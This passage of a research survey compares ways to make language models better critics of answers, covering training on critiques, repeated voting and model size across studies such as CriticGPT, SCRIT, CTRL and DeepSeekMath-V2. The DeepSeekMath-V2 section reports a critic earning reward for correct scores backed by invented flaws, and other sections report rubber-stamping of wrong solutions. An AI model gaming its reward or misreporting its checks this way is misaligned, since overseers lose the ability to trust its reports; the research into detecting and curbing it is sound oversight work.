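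The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how often these facts occurred in the training data. Coverage is a reasonable stand-in, but recent events may also differ from old ones in other ways, such as when they appeared in training. The researchers also suggest that *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) found no advantage for verification on a set of common factual questions because the model may already have had enough exposure to those facts to recall them.

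A model can have a large gap between verification and recall and still be a poor critic. Among the commercial GPT-5.4 models, the gap was 28 points for the full model, 33 for mini and 39 for nano, but verification accuracy fell from 73% to 63% to 39%. Nano had the widest gap because it recalled nothing, and its verification accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. More reasoning didn't make up for missing knowledge. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini accepted far more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%).

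The researchers also found some evidence of the update problem using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position in a neighbouring week than one picked at random from the top ten. The effect was strongest for the weeks immediately before and after, as one would expect if each week's chart had partly overwritten the last.

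### Examples made to teach checking

Developers can also train a model directly on judgements. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K problems, was an early and influential study that compared this approach with ordinary fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learned to write solutions. In the other approach, a second model, the verifier, learned to predict which of a generator's solutions were right. At test time, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem and the verifier chose the one it rated most likely to be right. With few training problems, the verifier brought no advantage, but it gained more than ordinary fine-tuning as the number of problems grew. Because the researchers scored the chosen answers, the result reflects both the verifier's skill and the benefit of having many attempts to choose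 from.

A verifier of this kind needs only a label for each solution. Written critiques are harder to obtain, because someone has to say what went wrong. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had a model write its own. They call the method SCRIT and applied it mainly to Qwen2.5-72B, the largest standard Qwen model in the ProcessBench comparison. It works as follows:

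1. Seven other models each write one solution to each of 452,000 mathematics problems. The researchers keep only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution and cap the number taken from each model, which leaves 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B reads a correct solution to a problem and writes down the key ideas and likely pitfalls.
3. It then goes through a different solution to the same problem, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution.
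4. The same model checks the correction without seeing the correct solution from step 2. If it finds any error, the researchers discard the critique.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on 170,000 of the 342,000 critiques that survive, in equal numbers for right and wrong solutions. They leave out the reference solutions, so the model has to learn to critique without one.

Steps 2 and 4 address what the researchers call rubber-stamping. Without a reference, the model often approved every step of a wrong solution. Even with one, it sometimes approved every step and rejected only the final answer because it didn't match the reference.

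The filter also changes what the training set contains. About 92% of the critiques of GSM8K solutions survived, compared with 27% for olympiad problems, so the set has the least data on the problems where critics are weakest. The model that approves the corrections tends to approve too much, so some bad critiques presumably get through. The answer key also contains errors. A specialised mathematics model produced it and a second model filtered out doubtful answers, but a hand check of 100 problems found about 85% of the answers right.

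### More examples or a larger model?

Tang and colleagues report two scores. *Critique-correction accuracy* is the share of solutions for which the critic ends with the right answer, averaged over three sets: deliberately wrong solutions, an even mix of right and wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-72B's own. *Error-identification F1* resembles the ProcessBench score, but the critic must also supply a valid correction, and naming a step next to the labelled one counts as correct. The score also includes results from a second test set, so it isn't comparable with the ProcessBench scores given earlier.

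| Critic | SCRIT training | Critique-correction accuracy | Error-identification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10,000 examples | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 170,000 examples | 58.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 53.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Trained | 56.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained | 51.2% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained | 41.7% | 12.5% |

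The accuracy of the model's corrected answers rose from 53.0% before any SCRIT training to 56.8% after 10,000 examples and 58.3% after 170,000. The researchers describe 53.0% as the score at 10,000 examples, but their more detailed results give the 56.8% figure. The first 10,000 examples therefore added 3.8 points, and the next 160,000 added only 1.5. Error identification slowed less, rising by 2.4 points with the first 10,000 examples and by 4.9 with the rest. More training data seems to keep improving error identification after the accuracy of corrected answers has nearly stopped rising.

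F1 rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in training data (between 10,000 and 170,000 examples) and by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in model size (between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters). Critique-correction accuracy rose by about 1 and 10 points, respectively. Model size appears to matter far more than the amount of training data, though this comparison is rough.

Fine-tuning on all 170,000 examples took several hours on 32 graphics processors, whereas a model ten times larger needs far more computing for pre-training and more each time it runs. A developer might reasonably prefer a four-point gain from more data to a nineteen-point gain from a larger model that needs so much more computing. The gain from size also includes everything the larger model had learned before it was trained on critiques. The results don't include scores from before critique training for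 the 1.5B and 7B models on these tests, so it is unclear how much the critiques added at those sizes. If each model wrote its own training critiques, as the method prescribes, the smaller ones probably also learned from worse examples.

The gain from increasing model size isn't constant either. Before SCRIT training, the 32B and 72B models scored about the same. After training, the 32B model beat the untrained 72B model on both measures, so over this narrower range, training on the examples helped more than doubling the number of parameters did.

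The gains also depended on which errors the critic was given. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions.

### The kind of example matters as much as the number

Tang and colleagues repeated the data experiment with critiques made in two other ways, using the same problems and solutions. When the model wrote critiques without a reference solution, accuracy levelled off at about 55%. When it first planted a bug in a correct solution and then critiqued the result, accuracy fell to 49.0% as the data grew, below the untrained model's 53.0%. The planted bugs were mostly simple and repetitive, such as basic arithmetic slips and confused variables. CriticGPT's developers avoided this problem by paying people to plant subtle bugs.

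Smaller changes to the recipe could also affect F1 by an amount comparable to adding many more examples. With 10,000 examples, dropping the self-check in step 4 lowered F1 by 3.0 points, more than half the gain from the additional 160,000 examples. Choosing problems on which the seven models mostly agreed, which tend to be easier, raised F1 by 2.1 points. Training on three wrong solutions for every right one gave a higher F1 than the reverse ratio (41.0% against 38.1%). Which model wrote the solutions made little difference, and some of the gaps are small enough to be noise.

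The subject of the training data had a larger effect. The researchers trained a separate critic on only 10,000 examples from science problems and tested it on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. It scored 67.4% on science questions, while the critic trained on 170,000 mathematics examples scored 61.4%. On mathematics questions, the mathematics critic scored higher, at 64.5% compared with 61.8%. Both critics beat the untrained model in both subjects, so the skill transfers to some extent.

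### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

Votes on internet forums are a much larger source of judgements. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where users had voted one answer above the other. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict the preferred answer. Such a *preference model* gives each answer a score *r* and writes no critique. The loss on a pair is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the preferred answer's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

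All three models learned from the same pairs, so this experiment varies the amount of checking data separately from model size, although the models still had different abilities from pre-training. During training, the researchers measured the loss on test sets that the forum data didn't cover. The results depended on what the model had to judge.

More training data most consistently helped models spot flaws deliberately built into an answer. In these test sets, the worse answer either contained an inserted factual error or read well but was incomplete or off topic. At all three model sizes, the loss fell steadily as a power law of the amount of data. Wang and colleagues infer that when preference models choose polished but faulty answers, the cause may be too little training data.

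Telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, code and specialist knowledge was harder. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of these sets, however many pairs it was trained on. The 7B model improved slightly on one set of programming problems and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder code and on graduate-level science. Only the 72B model improved on everything. More data therefore helped here only when the model was large enough, an interaction that the pooled compute figures for OLMo-2 would hide. The researchers call this emergence. The loss is a graded measure, so the pattern is unlikely to come from all-or-nothing scoring, the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. But three model sizes are too few to show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the change occurs, or how sudden it is. The loss can also rise without more wrong choices, if a model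 becomes more confident in the ones it already makes.

Many of the right-or-wrong sets used answers that models had produced themselves, while the sets on which even the 1.5B model improved used planted errors. This may explain part of the difference in results. A small model might learn the typical signs of a planted error without being able to tell whether a natural solution is correct. If so, tests built from planted errors would overstate how much a small critic gains from more data.

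More training data did not help models of any size predict the subjective preferences of people or GPT-4 on test sets including votes from a public chatbot comparison site, ratings by trained annotators and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. The 7B and 72B models also performed about equally on these sets. The researchers attribute part of this to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. On held-out forum pairs, they chose correctly 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy slowly improved on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and held steady on the rest. A model that has stopped favouring length will disagree more with judges who still favour it. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective sets,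 but more data still brought no improvement, and the researchers do not settle on a reason.

The source of the votes mattered too. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a common test of preference models, while models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0 and 69.0. Training on forum data before fine-tuning helped most when there were few human preference pairs to fine-tune on. For 72B models fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on one set of misleading answers from 83.1% to 89.8%. With 800,000 pairs, accuracy was about 87.5% with or without the forum training.

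## Can special training or longer reasoning replace a larger critic?

A larger critic is expensive because the developer has to pre-train a bigger model and then pay more for every answer it checks. It may be cheaper to train the existing model specifically to find errors, or to let it reason for longer or check each answer repeatedly. Researchers can express the gain as how much larger an ordinary critic would have to be to do equally well. Few studies allow that calculation, and the best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT.

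### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings, which are only useful if the raters notice its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company built CriticGPT to help them. McAleese and colleagues started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as ChatGPT and proceeded as follows:

1. Contractors plant a subtle bug in a program that ChatGPT wrote, and describe it.
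2. They compare four critiques of the flawed program, three written by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
3. The researchers train a reward model to predict how the contractors rank critiques overall.
4. They use reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the finished critic reviews a program, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps one with a high score.

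The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Without one, they may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique has missed, and many programs contain no serious bug at all. The team also trained critics only on unmodified programs, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse.

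On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons, and preferred them to ChatGPT's at the same rate. The human reviewers had spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

### The estimate of thirty times more compute

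To compare this training with model size, the team repeated it on smaller models from the GPT-4 family, some with only about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. At each scale, they compared a critic trained by reinforcement learning, without the search in step 5, with a ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs in both series, and the trained critics missed substantially fewer than the prompted models. By extending the ChatGPT trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT. If parameters and training text increased by the same factor, each would have to grow about 5.5 times.

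McAleese and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. It extends the trend well beyond the largest model they had, and it assumes that ChatGPT's training and data stay the same, whereas developers usually change both between models. Meta's three 70-billion-parameter models show how much difference such changes can make.

The estimate also applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was mostly trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, so it had no advantage in thoroughness to express as extra compute. That comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT had received more fine-tuning. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of fine-tuning. The training clearly helped, but the factor of 30 can't be used as a general conversion between training and compute.

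### More bugs caught, more false claims

After reinforcement learning, the critic raised fewer issues and a larger share of them were real, but it missed problems that ChatGPT mentioned. The search was designed to let users control this trade-off. It makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, tries four versions of each comment, keeps the best two and continues from there. It then selects the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but contain more false claims, so users can change the balance without retraining the critic.

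With the search, CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than ChatGPT and invented fewer problems, though still far more than human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims. The researchers did not know which balance between thoroughness and false claims would be best for producing training data, because testing that would have required training a separate model for each setting.

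### Rewarding a critique for the fix it leads to

Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters can prefer a critique for its style. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a critique by the revision it leads to. In its method, CTRL, a critic writes a critique of a program, and a fixed generator uses the critique to revise the program. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

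The researchers first fine-tuned the critic on critiques written with access to test results, but left those results out of the critic's input. Then, during reinforcement learning, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, and training compared each critique's reward with the group average. If one critique in four leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes that critique more likely and the other three less likely. If all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

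The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Fully trained | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Fully trained, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
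| Untrained, but shown test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved different skills. Fine-tuning made the critic's verdicts more accurate, raising its average F1 on passing and failing programs from 61.2 to 68.6, but the generator's revisions were no better overall. Reinforcement learning barely changed F1 (69.1) but raised the pass rate by 3.4 points, mostly because the critiques led the generator to break fewer correct programs. The fully trained critic was as useful without test results as the untrained critic was with them.

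The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of CodeContests problems by itself, 20.6% after five rounds of its own critiques, and 25.5% after five rounds with the CTRL critic. The benefit was almost entirely limited to CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained Qwen critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%).

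Programs changed more after CTRL critiques than after the generator's own, so the CTRL critic may sometimes have suggested a different solution instead of locating an error. The reward doesn't depend on which of these it did.

CTRL also doesn't show how much additional size the training can replace, because Xie and colleagues trained only the 32B critic. They chose that size after testing untrained critics of three sizes that could see test results. On average, 7B critics lowered the pass rate by 14% in relative terms, while 14B and 32B critics raised it by 14% and 16%. Each result seems to reflect a change of a few problems from a baseline of nine to eleven solved, so the difference between 14B and 32B is meaningless.

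### Small trained critics against much larger models

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 critics with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared one of them with that year's commercial models. To create the training data, they had Claude models prove theorems, writing each step both as an ordinary sentence and as a line of Lean, a formal language in which a program can check proofs. If Lean rejected a line, and a second model call judged that the mathematics rather than the syntax was at fault, the researchers labelled that sentence and all later ones as wrong. This gave them 10,634 labelled proofs with natural errors and no human annotation. The critics read only the sentences, not the Lean code.

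The table compares versions of the 4B critic. On the Lean-labelled set, the critic gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and olympiad columns show balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Critic | Lean-labelled proofs | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench F1 | Olympiad proof grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
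| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 79.8–84.9 | 80.7–85.4 |

The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all presumably many times larger than the 4-billion-parameter (4B) critic. The 4B critic matched them on proofs like those it had trained on, but was at least 14 points behind on olympiad proofs. Training on human step labels brought it level with the commercial models only on ProcessBench, where people also labelled the steps.

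Training probably raised the model's scores by more than it improved its skill at finding errors. The untrained model scored below chance on Hard2Verify, and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so training may have helped partly by teaching it the answer format. The Lean labels are also imperfect. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labeled wrong from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. A critic trained on such labels can learn their quirks, whereas the commercial models were only given a prompt.

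*LeanPRM* also tested whether more practice at mathematics would be enough. The version trained to solve problems for the same number of updates was no better at checking proofs than the untrained model.

Two other studies from 2026 compare training with size more directly. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a verifier chose among sampled answers to geometry problems. Going from 7B to 32B added about 4 points, while training data from the same field added 10 to 11 points at either size. If size kept adding points at the same rate, a model would have to be roughly 40 to 55 times larger to match the gain from the data. This estimate is as naive as OpenAI's and rests on only two training runs at 32B. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a trained 4B Qwen3 verifier scored 70.9 on a programming test and 66.0 on a question-answering test. Without training, a 14B model scored 64.6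 and 52.1, and a 24B model scored 50.3 and 63.0. The larger models came from other families, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

### Several checks of the same answer

All the training methods above change the critic before it sees the answer, but extra computing afterwards can also help. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one right and one wrong, with one CriticGPT critique of each. The critiques didn't significantly help the contractors pick the right solution, and a lack of extra computing may explain why. The researchers suspected the cause was that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw.

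Repeated checks help because a critic's output varies. If its attempts are independent, a critic that catches a certain error 40% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.6⁸) of catching it at least once in eight attempts. Likewise, a critic that wrongly flags a sound answer 5% of the time has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of doing so at least once in eight attempts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rejects a proof if any check flags it, and notes that more checks tend to raise recall and lower precision.

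A majority vote controls false alarms better, but it helps only where the critic is usually right. A vote of eleven verdicts on an answer is right 75% of the time if each verdict is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In practice, the majority verdict settles quickly as votes are added. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 87% of the time, and a vote of eleven matched it 95% of the time. These figures measure consistency, and a critic can be consistently wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measured the share of flawed proofs that a vote could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. For one model on university competition problems, this share was 41.4% with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64.

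Using different models as critics has limited benefit because they make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, which made ten judges worth 3.5. It also found that two judges whose training differed only in the random seed shared more errors than different models typically did. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), adding judges with the same blind spots can make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer.

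### Checking the critic's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second checker to filter out a critic's false alarms. The critic reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the researchers rewarded it only for how close its score came to an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the problem it cited didn't exist.

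To prevent this, experts rated the critic's analyses, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the problems the critic lists exist and whether they justify its score. The team then multiplied the critic's reward for accurate scores by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason could receive no reward. The average quality of the critic's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Expert ratings would be more convincing evidence of this improvement.

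The meta-verifier also lets the team turn repeated checks into training data. They run many analyses of each new proof and use several meta-verifications to test every analysis that reports a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The next critic can learn to find problems in one attempt that previously took many attempts to find. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no agreement rate.

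In the hardest competition tests, the final model wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones until a proof passed every check or it reached 16 rounds. Experts found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Because the model did much more writing as well as much more checking, these results don't show how much the checks contributed.

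### Thirty-two votes or a larger model

DeepSeek had already compared the effects of repeating judgements and increasing model size in early 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic for general questions, based on Google's Gemma-2-27B. For each question, the critic writes its own principles for judging the answers, uses them to critique each answer, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The researchers use more computing by running the critic several times and adding up the scores. They also trained a second model to rate the judgements, and used its ratings to discard the worse half before adding.

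On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter critic scored 86.0 with one judgement, 88.5 with a vote over 32 judgements, and 90.4 when the filter was added to the vote. Without the filter, the vote was about as good as a single judgement from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, so on this test repeated judgements made up for a 25-fold difference in size.

Running the 27B critic 32 times took more computation than running the 671B model once. The 32 runs use 864 billion parameters in total, while the 671B model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The smaller model still takes less computation to train and needs less memory.

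The gains were also smaller on other tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, the score rose from 67.9 with one randomly sampled judgement to 71.0 with 32. But a single judgement made by always choosing the most probable next token scored 69.9, so much of the gain from voting came from cancelling the randomness of sampling. On the benchmark closest to error detection, which tests whether the critic prefers correct answers, that single judgement scored 59.8. Using 32 votes raised the score to only 60.4, and the filter raised it to 63.2.

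Reinforcement learning made repeated judgements more useful. With eight judgements instead of one, the finished critic gained 2.7 points on average, while the fine-tuned version before reinforcement learning gained 1.5.

Longer reasoning did not help when Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 300 general questions from RewardBench. It did worse than their 236B critic. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests why the benefit varies. Longer reasoning helps in mathematics and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps, but it changes little when the better answer is obvious, and it can hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

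### Comparisons at equal compute

Eight attempts by one critic take about as much computing as one attempt by a critic eight times larger, if their outputs are equally long. The ProcessBench results allow a rough comparison. Voting over eight attempts raised the standard Qwen2.5 model's score by about 4 points at 32B and 3 points at 72B, but seems to have lowered it at 7B, from about 37 to 32.6. With single attempts, an eightfold increase in size raised the score by about 19 points in this family, so the larger model was a far better use of the same computing. The reasoning model QwQ gained 22 points from voting, about as much as the standard models gained from an eightfold increase in size.

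A common alternative to using a critic is to generate more answers and choose the most frequent one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared verifiers that give only a score with verifiers that write out their reasoning, using equal compute on competition mathematics. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% as much compute as generating them. Combining the scores with the vote over answers worked better than written verification until the budget reached about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate and score those 32 solutions. Beyond that, additional solutions helped little, and written verification worked better.

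In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier checked solutions step by step and either certified an answer or declined to. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time. Running the solver, a 14B Qwen3 model, eight times and accepting an answer only if all eight attempts agreed gave 82.9% right (29 of 35). With so few answers, a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. The verifier wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to eight or nine attempts by the solver. It also read about 72,000 tokens per problem, and counting those raises the equivalent to 19 attempts.

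The compute trade-off is better when the critic is much smaller than the generator. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that its method saves compute overall with probes of 19 million parameters, because checking takes almost no compute and the generator writes fewer tokens.

### Effects on the size curve

Special training mostly improves critics across model sizes. In the geometry study, the right data added about the same number of points at 7B and 32B. CriticGPT's training helped across the whole range of compute, and *LeanPRM* improved critics at all three sizes on three of its five tests. The gains are largest for errors like those in the training data. The forum votes described earlier are an exception, because they consistently improved judgements of correctness only in the 72B model.

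Voting tends to make performance rise more steeply with critic size, as it did for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on ProcessBench. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common, and larger critics are right more often. In *AgentV-RL*, larger verifiers also made better use of a bigger pool of answers. When the pool grew from 32 to 128 answers to mathematics problems, the 4B verifier's selections improved by 5.2 points and the 0.6B verifier's by 2.4. On a harder set, the 4B verifier gained 2.9 points and the 0.6B verifier lost 0.8.

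Voting can only bring out skill that a critic already has, since it leaves the model unchanged. Much of what reinforcement learning does is probably similar. It rewards the model's own critiques, so in CTRL the critic learns nothing from an error that no critique in the group helps to fix. CriticGPT's training data also contained only about 12 million tokens of model-written critiques, compared with trillions of tokens in pre-training. But some training fails to bring out the skill, as the problem-solving version in *LeanPRM* shows, and the skill can be hard to measure. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

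Training and repeated checks can make up for a good deal of model size when a critic already catches an error some of the time. If it never catches the error, voting over more checks won't help, and reinforcement learning has no correct critiques to reward. The critic then needs better pre-training, more parameters or outside information such as test results.

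## Does critique improve as fast as problem solving?

Larger models are usually better critics, but they also write better answers, with fewer and often subtler mistakes. A critic can keep up with a generator only if its skill grows at least as fast as the generator's. The two rates are hard to compare because problem solving and critique have no common unit, so researchers have had to construct one.

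### Why checking should be easier than solving

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains every number once, but filling in the grid usually takes much longer. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Saunders and colleagues use this difference between checking and solving to explain why a model might recognise mistakes that it could not avoid making. They also give the everyday example that criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story.

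Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person may know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another smile looks false. Checking a proposed solution to climate change may require answering economic questions as hard as the original one. Confirming that an answer is correct can also be harder than confirming an error. A single test can confirm a reported bug, but to confirm that a program has no bugs, a critic has to consider every input it might receive.

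Checking can be easier than solving without improving at the same rate. Suppose a small model solves 30% of problems and a large one solves 60%. Checking is still the easier task whether the models' accuracy at it rises from 70% to 75% or from 70% to 95%. The theory of NP describes how work grows with problem size when a computer uses the best possible method, but language models use whatever methods they learned in training, and their training text probably contains far more solutions than critiques.

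Saunders and colleagues tested how the two skills change together when models criticise their own answers.

### Larger models as critics of their own summaries

The OpenAI team chose a task in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, usually in two to ten sentences. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. One question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king. The answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the story is set in a video game.

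Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions with summaries. They also criticised summaries written by models, marked which model-written critiques were helpful, and revised flawed summaries. The team trained each of the five models on all these tasks together, so the generator and critic had the same knowledge. Because the team ranked the models by loss after fine-tuning, the results show whether critique improves with general capability, but not how much it improves when parameters increase tenfold.

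The stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise. Contractors found a flaw in more than 85% of the summaries from the weakest models and in fewer than 70% of those from the strongest. Even so, the stronger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries, both across all summaries and across only those in which a contractor had independently found a flaw. The team also had each model criticise the others' summaries, and concluded that the models' ability to criticise was improving faster than their summaries were becoming harder to criticise.

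This conclusion depends on the contractors' judgement, and they missed many flaws. In a separate experiment with longer passages, they found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries alone and in 78% when they could see eight critiques written by the model. Some of the additional flaws were trivial. To test whether the critiques also helped with real errors, some contractors wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Others found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of these contractors' critiques valid either way (73% alone and 71% with help). The model's critiques were therefore useful, although people still wrote helpful critiques considerably more often than the best model did.

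Saunders and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. It was less clear on their artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and they wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also did not know whether the trend would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Developers now routinely train models that way, so this uncertainty matters more than it did in 2022.

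### Revision worked only in the larger models

The team also tested whether models could use critiques to improve their summaries. Each model revised its own summary, either directly or after reading a critique it wrote. It could keep the original if it rated the revision lower.

The larger models improved their summaries with both methods, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. Without the option of keeping the original summary, the small models did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique.

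Larger models could clearly revise their work, but it is less certain that written critiques helped them do so. Revising from a critique appeared to work better than revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Using the extra computing to write eight direct revisions and choose the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Putting three skills on one scale

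Saunders and colleagues needed a way to compare writing an answer, recognising a poor answer and explaining what is wrong with it. They did this by measuring how good an answer each skill produces:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, estimates the probability that each contains a flaw, and keeps the one with the lower estimate.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how valid and serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

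One of their measures is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the selected answer to one drawn at random from the generator. Generation alone scores 50% by definition. A perfect selector choosing between two answers scores 75% if the random answer is drawn from the same two. Half the time the random answer is the selected one, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the selected answer wins. With *N* answers to choose from, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

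For tasks with right and wrong answers, the win rate follows directly from accuracy:

win rate = (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before selection) / 2

If selection raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the win rate is 55%.

Discrimination and critique both beat plain generation, except on tasks that the models could not do at all. On summaries, both advantages may have grown slightly with model capability, so critique at least kept pace with generation. Discrimination also beat critique on summaries, by a margin that stayed about constant as capability increased. The researchers infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge about flaws that their critiques leave out.

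On the artificial tasks, discrimination was better than critique for logic puzzles but worse for addition and reading comprehension. As models grew, critique may have improved relative to discrimination on most of these tasks, but the opposite happened on reading comprehension.

Critique can outperform discrimination because a person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checks whether each critique is valid, so a model can benefit from a lucky guess. The discriminator gets no such check. However, it can use clues that would be useless as a critique. For example, it might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries often contain flaws, without identifying what is wrong with this one.

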